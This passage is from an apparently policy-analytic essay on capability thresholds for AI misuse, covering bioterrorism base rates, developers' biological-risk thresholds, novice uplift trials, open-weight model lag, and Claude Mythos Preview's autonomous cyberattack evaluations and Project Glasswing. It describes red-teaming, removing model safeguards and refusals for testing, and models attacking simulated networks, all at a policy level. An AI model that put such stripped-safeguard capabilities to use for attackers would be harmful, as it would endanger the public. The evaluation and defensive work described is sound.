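*E* is much smaller than the number of people who can download a model. Sotos counts only those who can make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale, and he assumes it never fails. He also treats defences as reducing *E*, since a person whose attack would be stopped doesn't control a means of ending civilisation.

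### How often capable people attack

Sotos's survival times all depend on *P*, but he had data only on the number of skilled people. Past cases provide some evidence about *P*. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) examined 565 cases from 1990 to 2020 in which ideologically motivated groups or individuals used, planned to use or threatened to use such weapons. Biological agents were involved in 123 cases and killed 19 people. Nuclear weapons or materials were involved in 18 and killed nobody. A narrower count in *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019.

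Tin and colleagues' data exclude purely criminal cases. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) includes them and gives a rate of about one biological crime and one bioterrorism incident a year. Many of these were hoaxes or harmed nobody. The best-known case, the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001, killed five people.

Attacks may be rare because few people are able to carry them out, or because few of those who are able want to. If a lack of ability has held attackers back, spreading that ability will bring many more attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie take this view of catastrophic attacks. They point out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, and that a group called R.I.S.E. wanted to destroy most of humanity to protect nature. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How I think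 about catastrophic biological risk part II*, also attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits, and expects that many people would be motivated to attack if the technology were widely available. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) adds people like school shooters, who want to kill as many others as possible before they die.

Evidence that few people are willing to cause mass harm comes from those who already have dangerous means. For *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, researchers consulted people from over 30 Swiss life-science institutes, and only one reported involvement in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. Airline pilots could also kill hundreds of people at any time. According to *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, 4.1% of commercial pilots in one survey had recently thought about self-harm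 or felt they would be better off dead, yet pilot suicide accounted for only 24 of 7,244 fatal aircraft accidents in the United States from 1993 to 2012. However, suicide differs from mass murder, and a share of accidents does not measure how likely any one pilot is to act.

Wide availability doesn't always lead to more attacks either. Deadly chemicals are common in industry, but *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* found that incidents fell from 32 in 2016 to three to five a year in 2020–2021. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Bostrom in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups were doing more damage over time, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking.

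These are reasons to doubt very high values of *p*, but they don't show that *p* is low enough. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its chance per trial is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Suppose 10,000 people had been able to start a deadly epidemic throughout the 31 years that Tin and colleagues cover, and none of them did. The upper limit on *p* would then be about 1 in 100,000 a year, the same value as in the table. If only 100 people had been able to, *p* could be as high as 1 in 1,000. So 31 years without such an attack are compatible with a value of *p* at which a million capable people would make an attack almost certain.

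### People who gain the ability later

The formula uses the same *p* for everyone, but people who gain an ability late may differ from those who had it first. Suppose 10,000 trained scientists each have a 1 in 10 million chance of attacking in a given year. The chance of an attack that year is 0.1%. If a cheap tool then gives the ability to 990,000 other people, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, an attack becomes almost certain. No one could have foreseen this from the scientists' good record. Years of training and work alongside colleagues may filter out some dangerous people, and a tool that makes the training unnecessary removes that filter.

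The difference could also go the other way, because people who badly want to cause harm may work hard to acquire the means. The chemist who led Aum Shinrikyo's sarin work before its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway had a master's degree in organic chemistry. If the most determined attackers already have the skills they need, those who gain them later may be less dangerous on average. In Sotos's extreme case, someone learns the technology specifically to end civilisation. That person's *P* is 1, and it hardly matters how many others have the same ability.

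People also imitate each other. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* found that the share of fatal accidents caused by pilot suicide was 3.68 times as high in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though that year had only four such suicides. The share was about normal again by the third year. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* counted three suicides among 454 fatal accidents in the United States in the two years after a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015, compared with six among 1,292 in the five years before. These numbers are too small to show whether the rate rose.

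If imitation clusters attacks without changing their average number, it lowers the chance of any attack in a given year. For example, if 10,000 people produce an average of 0.1 attacks a year but attacks always come in fives, that chance falls from 9.5% to 2%. Clustering would help against a pathogen that needs only one release. It would make easy nukes worse, because attackers might destroy several cities before anyone could respond, and Bostrom expects the first attack to give more people the idea.

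Uncertainty about *p* also changes the result. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 100,000, which averages 1 in 100,000. With a million capable people, the chance of an attack this year is about 50%, rather than nearly 100%. Sotos claims that replacing his single *P* with a spread of values around the same average would make survival less likely. This is true if individuals differ around a known average, but not if the average itself is unknown, as it is here.

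### From intention to harm

So far *p* has been the chance that a capable person carries out a successful attack in a given year, which combines the chance that they try with the chance that the attempt works. A *p* of 1 in 100,000 could mean that 1 in 1,000 capable people try each year and 1 in 100 attempts works.

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) model a biological attack as a chain of steps that an attacker must complete. They assume that weak actors are far more numerous than powerful ones but less likely to succeed at any given step. When the chain is long, the attacker is likely to be powerful, because even small chances of failure at each step add up quickly for weaker actors. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely attackers. Easy nukes is the extreme case, with hardly any steps.

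An AI model may help with only some of the steps in an attack. If an attack has five steps and an attacker has an even chance at each, about 3% of attempts succeed. A model that makes one step certain raises this to about 6%. But if four steps have even odds and the fifth succeeds only once in 10,000 tries, only one attempt in 10,000 will work even if the model makes the first four certain. Anyone setting a capability threshold therefore needs to consider the hardest remaining step, because help with easier steps may add little danger until something else makes the hard one easier.

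Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biological weapons have such a step. An attacker who designs a new organism can't calculate how it will spread, because that depends mostly on the people, animals or environment it spreads through. Testing this in realistic conditions is slow and expensive, and Montague estimates it is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He concludes that only well-resourced groups deliberately trying to cause harm could produce a new agent with global effects, which would make *N* very small however many people had access to the design tools. His argument is theoretical, since there are no data on modern attempts.

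The argument is also weaker for known viruses, which are already known to spread. Montague considers these less dangerous because health authorities know how to respond. If smallpox returned, for instance, doctors would already have vaccines and would recognise the emergency once they correctly diagnosed the first patients. But an attack that authorities eventually contained could still kill a great many people, and far more attackers might be able to carry one out.

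## Biological weapons and the untrained attacker

An epidemic started with a known virus is the closest real counterpart to Bostrom's easy nukes. If lack of skill stops most would-be attackers, a model that supplies the skill is dangerous whether or not more capable models exist. Biological weapons are therefore the strongest real candidate for an absolute threshold, though it is hard to specify the threshold and to determine whether a model has reached it.

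### The wording of the thresholds

The large developers have settled on nearly the same threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the safety rules of six companies, all of which have some version of it. A model reaches the threshold if it gives people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help than other available resources in obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat.

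Some companies add a second, higher threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "High" if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI would then halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

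Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also separates two capability levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A CB-2 model can replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new weapon. With its help, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

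| Threshold | What the wording fixes | What it leaves to judgement or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, shared threshold | People with limited scientific expertise; biological threats | "Significantly"; "other available resources" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2025 | An attacker with few resources; a mass-casualty event | "Significantly"; "substantial increase" |
| Meta, May 2025 | Small groups of low or moderate skill succeed at complex laboratory work | How complex the work must be |
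| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background; known threats; the tools of 2021 as baseline | "Meaningful" |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model does the whole job | How reliably they must succeed |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | A basic technical background; known weapons; potential for catastrophe | "Significantly"; no baseline year |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A model that replaces a leading specialist; the best models of 2023 as baseline; harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Which expertise is "currently" the main barrier |

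A threshold based on a comparison is relative only if its baseline changes over time. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at the tools of 2021, whereas the "other available resources" grow with each new model. In 2025 Anthropic measured help for novices against the online resources of 2023, but its current definition of CB-1 doesn't specify a year, so it is unclear from the definition alone whether the baseline is still fixed.

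"Significant" and "meaningful" also leave open how much help is too much, even when the rest of the sentence is fixed. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 7%, one evaluator could call the 40% relative increase significant, while another could call a rise of two percentage points trivial. Anthropic uses the two words almost interchangeably. Its policy uses "significantly help" for CB-1, but according to the September 2026 report on its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic judged that the model could "meaningfully help". An evaluator who has grown used to capable models may also demand more before calling their help significant, which would raise the threshold without anyone rewriting it.

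CB-2 used to have this weakness too. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, the older wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In May 2026 Anthropic replaced it with the present test of whether a model can substitute for a leading specialist, and called the change a clarification. The new wording is more absolute, because it names a job that the model can or can't do, and it may also be harder to meet. Anthropic's June 2026 report on *Claude Fable 5* and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet placed it below CB-2. That finding would have come close to meeting the older threshold.

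### Benchmarks and written plans

No single test shows that a model has crossed one of these thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Question sets and simulated laboratory tasks measure what the model knows. In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift trials measure what people achieve when they use it.

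Models already outscore human experts on the first kind of test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, uses more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which experts with doctorates scored 38%. Models first beat that score in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%, reaching about 61%. They were also up to 90% better than experts at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment. In late 2024 they began to write workable step-by-step protocols for experiments, some of which the institute confirmed in a laboratory.

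Trials with written plans also found large effects. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for producing a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance of success was less than 4.7 times as high. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

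Anthropic ran a trial on a different part of the problem, planning how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps an attacker would need. The institute recorded no trial of this kind at the six other developers it examined, among them Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

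### A trial in a real laboratory

An attacker with a good plan must still be able to carry out the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial of whether models help novices with such work. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they worked with is a standard research tool that doesn't cause disease.

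The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Before the assignment, everyone received four hours of training in how to use such models. The researchers set each goal but supplied no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

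The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people who could use models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). With so few successes, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

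Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that access helps at all. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 8.7%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered comparison.

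Models helped most with growing cells, where 69% of the model group succeeded, about six days sooner than the internet group, of whom 55% succeeded. People with models also got further through the work. Four of the tasks were divided into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the internet group completed the step in 21 of the 22 comparisons. But this didn't lead to more people finishing within the eight weeks.

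The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, and experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is good evidence that a mid-2025 model did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

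In the group without models, five people with almost no experience completed the core sequence using search engines and videos. They had a working laboratory, ready supplies and a simplified version of the DNA work, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project, so their results don't show that they could have made a weapon. Still, the level of skill that developers worry about was not entirely out of reach before AI, which makes it more important for a threshold to define a significant increase.

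### Why the results disagree

The benchmarks and the laboratory trial measured different things, and part of the gap between their results comes from how much time people had. In Anthropic's planning trial, people had up to two days, so a model that finds the right information immediately gives its user a large advantage. Over eight weeks, someone with a search engine can find much of the same information and try again after each failure. In the laboratory trial, the model group first requested materials sooner than the others but asked for the correct ones about as often.

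Experts also write the benchmark questions, using technical language and including the relevant facts. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Poor use can't be the whole explanation, though, since Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

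Some of the failures came from the models, which often produced incorrect genetic sequences and suggested the wrong reagents for assembling DNA. DNA assembly was the only task whose final step more people completed without a model than with one. The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar weakness in its own tests, where models could look up the sequences they needed in online databases but struggled to put them together in the right order.

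That kind of weakness can disappear quickly. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors with sequences, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their trial ended in August 2025, and several generations of models have come out since. Lack of manual skill is likely to remain a barrier for longer, but attackers may have more time to learn than the trial's participants, who had eight weeks and weren't allowed to study outside their sessions. Anthropic's 2025 definition assumed an attacker with money and up to a year.

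### Safeguards before proof

Developers adopted safeguards without waiting for a trial like this one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied protections it calls ASL-3, which include stronger security against theft of the model and automated filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic had been unable to rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping novices, though its *System card* (2025) did not claim that it had. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in an interview reproduced by the Longterm Wiki that someone might try to make something like COVID with the model's help, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

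Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected its next models to reach the High level. In July, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

The case for acting early rests on the unequal costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that a model has reached the threshold, *H* the harm to expect from releasing such a model without safeguards, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including the honest researchers whose questions the filters block. If the safeguards prevent the harm, they are worth having whenever

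*q* × *H* > *C*

If the harm from an attack is a hundred times the cost of safeguards, a 1% chance that the model has reached the threshold is enough to justify them. Real safeguards prevent only part of the harm, which raises the chance needed, but the harm from an epidemic could be very large, which would lower it.

Proof also takes too long. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time the companies had already replaced the tested models. A developer that relied on such evidence would always get it after the release. The delay would do more harm with an open-weight model, since nobody can add filters to copies that other people already have.

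The drawback is that nobody may ever find out whether the original judgement was right. In its summary of the tests on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed because the model is more capable than earlier ones that it had "conservatively treated" the same way. The cautious judgement of 2025 has become a precedent, so in practice the threshold is now the capability of the first models that Anthropic could not show were below CB-1. That level is fixed, even though nobody has shown that it matches the written definition.

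For CB-2, Anthropic gives doubt less weight. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. The news site gentic.news argues that gaps in the evidence bias such decisions towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would push them towards caution. Anthropic did add broader safeguards to the public version that restrict help with some advanced biology that has both good and harmful uses, so the formal decision on CB-2 mattered less than it might have.

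### The judgements of September and October 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and, as with its predecessors, treats it as CB-1 but not CB-2. It applies CB-1 because the model is about as capable as earlier models in that category. For CB-2, the company relied on red-teaming by specialists, who found that the model struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misdescribed the scientific literature after reading only the summaries of papers, and made errors that a user without expertise wouldn't notice. The same weaknesses had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold.

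*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2, but notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. One automated test may have underrated the model, because the human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources. The reviewers' main objection is that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had let outsiders examine the model for other risks.

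In October Anthropic released a small, fast model called Claude Haiku 5.5. It is well behind the company's best model, and Anthropic says it is not at the frontier, but the company still treats it as CB-1 and applies the same filters it used for the larger Claude Opus 5. A year earlier, The Decoder reported, the previous Haiku had come out under the lighter ASL-2 protections. About 17 months after Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic could not clear, the company's smallest class of model was in the same category.

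Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 less extensively because the model was behind the frontier. The company used only automated tests, on which the model scored about the same as or higher than the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5, and left out trials with human experts and participants. That is reasonable for CB-2, because a model that is clearly weaker than others below the threshold is probably below it too. For CB-1, the lighter testing is safe only because Anthropic assumed the model had reached the threshold. A company that used the same shortcut to clear a small model would be checking less carefully because the model was behind the frontier, even though the danger doesn't depend on the frontier.

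The evidence for putting Haiku 5.5 in this category has another weakness. In June, Anthropic had judged, with stated uncertainty, that Sonnet 5 gave only "limited" uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. If Haiku 5.5 is about as helpful as Sonnet 5, its uplift may also be limited. Its classification shows how one developer applies an absolute threshold, but does not establish that small models can already make untrained people capable of bioterrorism.

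### Applying the two tests

If a model can guide a novice through making a known virus, the danger under the frontier test does not change when better models appear, unless someone uses those models for defence.

Under the access test, the danger rises as more people obtain the model. If one user in a million has a laboratory, enough patience and the desire to start an epidemic, a hundred million users would include a hundred such people.

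How many more people could carry out an attack depends on what they need besides information. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information may not be enough without a laboratory and dangerous materials, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* calls these barriers real but "not absolute". The barriers limit how many users could become attackers, but they don't make that number depend on how far the model is behind the frontier, so both tests support an absolute threshold.

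The case is weaker for new weapons because wider access adds fewer attackers. CB-2 concerns well-funded teams, of which there are few, and Montague's argument about the difficulty of testing how a new organism spreads suggests that even these would often fail. But a new weapon could do more damage than a known one, and a model that can replace a leading specialist keeps that ability when a better model appears. A model's absolute capability still matters more than its lead over other models, though fewer people could exploit it.

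### What defenders can do with better models

The strongest objection to an absolute threshold is that defenders will have better models than attackers. Anthropic considered this objection in an earlier version of its policy, writing that help for novices could greatly increase the number of people able to cause catastrophic damage and that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". OpenAI also warns that a new biological agent of the most dangerous kind would meet "few available societal safeguards".

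Faster vaccines are the obvious hope for defence, but a better model for designing them would have saved very little time during the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines with results from large trials that December. Nearly all of the eleven months in between went on testing and manufacturing. Models may come to shorten testing and production as well, but people will still have to volunteer for trials, wait for results and build factories.

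Governments and vaccine funders have since adopted a goal of 100 days. Even that is slow compared with an epidemic. If infections double every week and nothing slows them, they multiply by 2^(100/7), or about 20,000, in 100 days, so 100 infections become two million. A vaccine would still save many lives after that. Masks, distancing and early detection could slow the spread in the meantime, and a well-prepared country might already have a stock of vaccine against a known virus. For an agent that doesn't spread between people, such as anthrax, most of the harm may be done before a new vaccine exists.

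Screening acts earlier, when an attacker tries to buy DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious customers. This reduces the chance of success for any attacker who needs to buy DNA, whichever model they use. Better models could also help with screening, for example by recognising disguised dangerous sequences. Anthropic was concerned enough about disguised sequences to include evasion of screening among the tests in its 2025 system card.

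A supplier can improve its screening software in months, but getting every supplier to use it takes longer, and an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Screening works best against known organisms, because a new one may not resemble anything on the list. If nearly all suppliers screened well, governments would have good reason to raise the threshold for models that help with known viruses, but less reason to raise it for CB-2.

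OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes Rosalind Biodefense, a programme the company announced in May 2026 to help trusted developers build tools against epidemics. Its stated aim is for AI to strengthen preparedness faster than it increases risk. The aim is sensible, but a model can help an attacker as soon as the attacker has it, while a vaccine or screening system takes months or years to reach the people it protects. Giving defenders a better model doesn't offset the danger until those protections are in place, and for some biological agents it may never do so.

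### Specialised biological models

The general models discussed so far answer questions on any subject. Other models work directly with biological data, such as protein or gene sequences. They can be very good at one narrow task and useless at everything else, and some, like AlphaFold, need little computation to train. American officials recognised this in a 2023 executive order, which set a much lower computation threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

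A rule based on the general frontier would miss such a model, because the model may score nothing on a test of general ability. Even among general models, a higher rank on a general index doesn't always mean more skill at biology. Anthropic found that, on one part of a test, the small Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, better than the much stronger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Haiku 5.5 then struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, so this is a small exception and not a dangerous capability.

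A specialised model is of limited use to an untrained attacker, who wouldn't know what to enter or what to do with the output, so these models matter mainly for the thresholds that cover experts and new weapons. That could change if general models learn to operate the specialised ones. The UK AI Security Institute tested models that could search the web and use software for analysing biological data, and concluded that this might cut some design work from weeks to days and open it to people without specialist training. Someone could then pair an older general model with a new specialised tool. Neither would need to be near the frontier, and an evaluator who tested each one alone might find both acceptable.

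### When open-weight models should reach the level

If the threshold is a fixed level of capability, open-weight models should reach it soon after closed ones. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold in May 2025. Counting from then, Epoch AI's delay of four to six months on its general index gives September to November 2025, and its delay of eight to ten months on private benchmarks gives January to March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, which relied on outside data, put the general delay at four to eight months, within the same range. Open-weight models should therefore have been about as helpful as Opus 4 by the spring of 2026, or by the summer if the difficulty of biology added a few months.

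Scores for general AI capability are consistent with this estimate. GPT-5 was among the strongest models in the laboratory trial, and participants could use it for the trial's last two weeks. By April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Anyone who can run a model of that size can therefore use an AI with roughly the same general ability as those the novices used, and no company can filter their questions.

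Biology could still lag behind, because an open-weight developer may remove dangerous material from the training data, and filters on closed models make it harder to copy their answers about pathogens. An early result from OpenAI fits this possibility. In August 2025 the company reported that its open-weight model gpt-oss did worse on biological threats than its closed model o3, which it had placed below High, even after researchers retrained gpt-oss to do as well as possible on them. But that was three months after Opus 4, before the earliest date in the estimate, so the result doesn't test the prediction.

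A proper test would give an open-weight model from 2026 the same biology evaluations that Opus 4 took and compare the scores. The evaluators would first have to remove the model's refusals and retrain it on the relevant biology, because anyone who downloads the model can try to do both. If the model then matched Opus 4, consistency would require treating it as CB-1, no matter how much more capable frontier models had become. If it fell well short in biology while matching Opus 4 elsewhere, filtering the training data would look like a useful defence.

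## Cyberattack and the lead of the best models

In biology, a better model does little for defenders until someone has made a vaccine or started to screen orders. A better model can more easily help protect software. Many cyberattacks depend on a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers never intended. A model that can find this flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the program, and can often help them write a patch, which users receive as an update.

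This makes cyberattack the strongest candidate for a relative threshold. Suppose defenders have the best model and attackers have one that is six months behind. The defenders search their software first and repair every flaw that the older model could find, along with many that it couldn't. The older model is then harmless against this software, even though it is as capable as before. On this view, a model is most dangerous when it first overtakes all others, because nobody has yet looked for the flaws that only it can find. Its developer should take the most care then, and can take less once defenders have had time to use the model.

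For this to work, defenders must get the better model first, find and repair the flaws that attackers would have found, and get the repairs onto the computers people use before attackers get a comparable model.

### What a small lead is worth

In a zero-sum contest, one side gains exactly what the other loses, so only their relative strength matters. If two chess players improve equally, each will win as often as before. A small lead can matter a great deal, because whoever is ahead takes the whole prize. For example, a sprinter who is reliably 1% faster than her rival wins every race.

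The search for any one flaw resembles a zero-sum contest, because the attacker gets nothing from a flaw that the defender repairs first. Cyberattack as a whole isn't strictly zero-sum, since a hospital that loses its records suffers far more than the criminals gain.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that a certain model can find, and defenders using that model find half of the remaining ones each month. After *m* months, the number left is

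1,000 × (½)^*m*

If attackers get the same model four months later, about 62 flaws are left, compared with about 8 after seven months. The rate is invented, and a real search would slow down as the easy flaws ran out, but the example shows why a lead of a few months could matter so much.

Searching faster helps defenders much less if they have no head start. Suppose both sides begin on the same day, luck plays a large part in who finds a flaw first, and defenders search ten times as fast as attackers. Defenders will find any given flaw first about 10 times out of 11. Attackers may need only one flaw, and they will still be first to about 91 out of 1,000.

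### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic (2026) claimed that AI models could now outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of a separate set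 of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. This version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial site, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed Cooling Tower.

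These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model started with network access and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, and AISI found that it completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, where it could filter requests, so the public did not get the capability AISI had measured. But if attackers had bypassed those filters, defenders would have had a head start of only weeks.

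### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

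Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. The clearest record of repairs comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The update gives no total for the repairs that partners made to their own software.

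More is known about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and classified 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those classified as serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

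Anthropic gave some reasons for the low number. Maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged that many maintainers were overloaded, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

The number of repairs had risen little by the autumn. Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws listed 37,966 findings and 217 repairs on 2 November, only 15 more repairs than in early September, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who follows the ledger, regards this as a staggering failure.

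The ledger probably misses many repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September, when the ledger listed 202. The ledger also appears to leave out the partners' own software, where companies like Mozilla made their repairs. Most of the findings are unconfirmed, so 37,966 is not a count of real flaws awaiting repair. Still, after seven months, a few hundred repairs to open-source software had been documented, while the model had produced tens of thousands of reports of possible flaws.

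Most of the delay came from people checking the model's findings. Five months into the programme, fewer than 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer. In October Anthropic began offering projects an automated scanner, which leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about curl, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

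Anthropic's May update also describes faster repairs made with a less capable model. Companies used Claude Security, a product based on the publicly available Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteers. For these repairs, control over the software seems to have mattered more than having the best model.

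It is also uncertain how far ahead Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it was better than other models and complains that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. AISI's tests showed a lead, but mainly in carrying out attacks. If Schneier is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models they already had.

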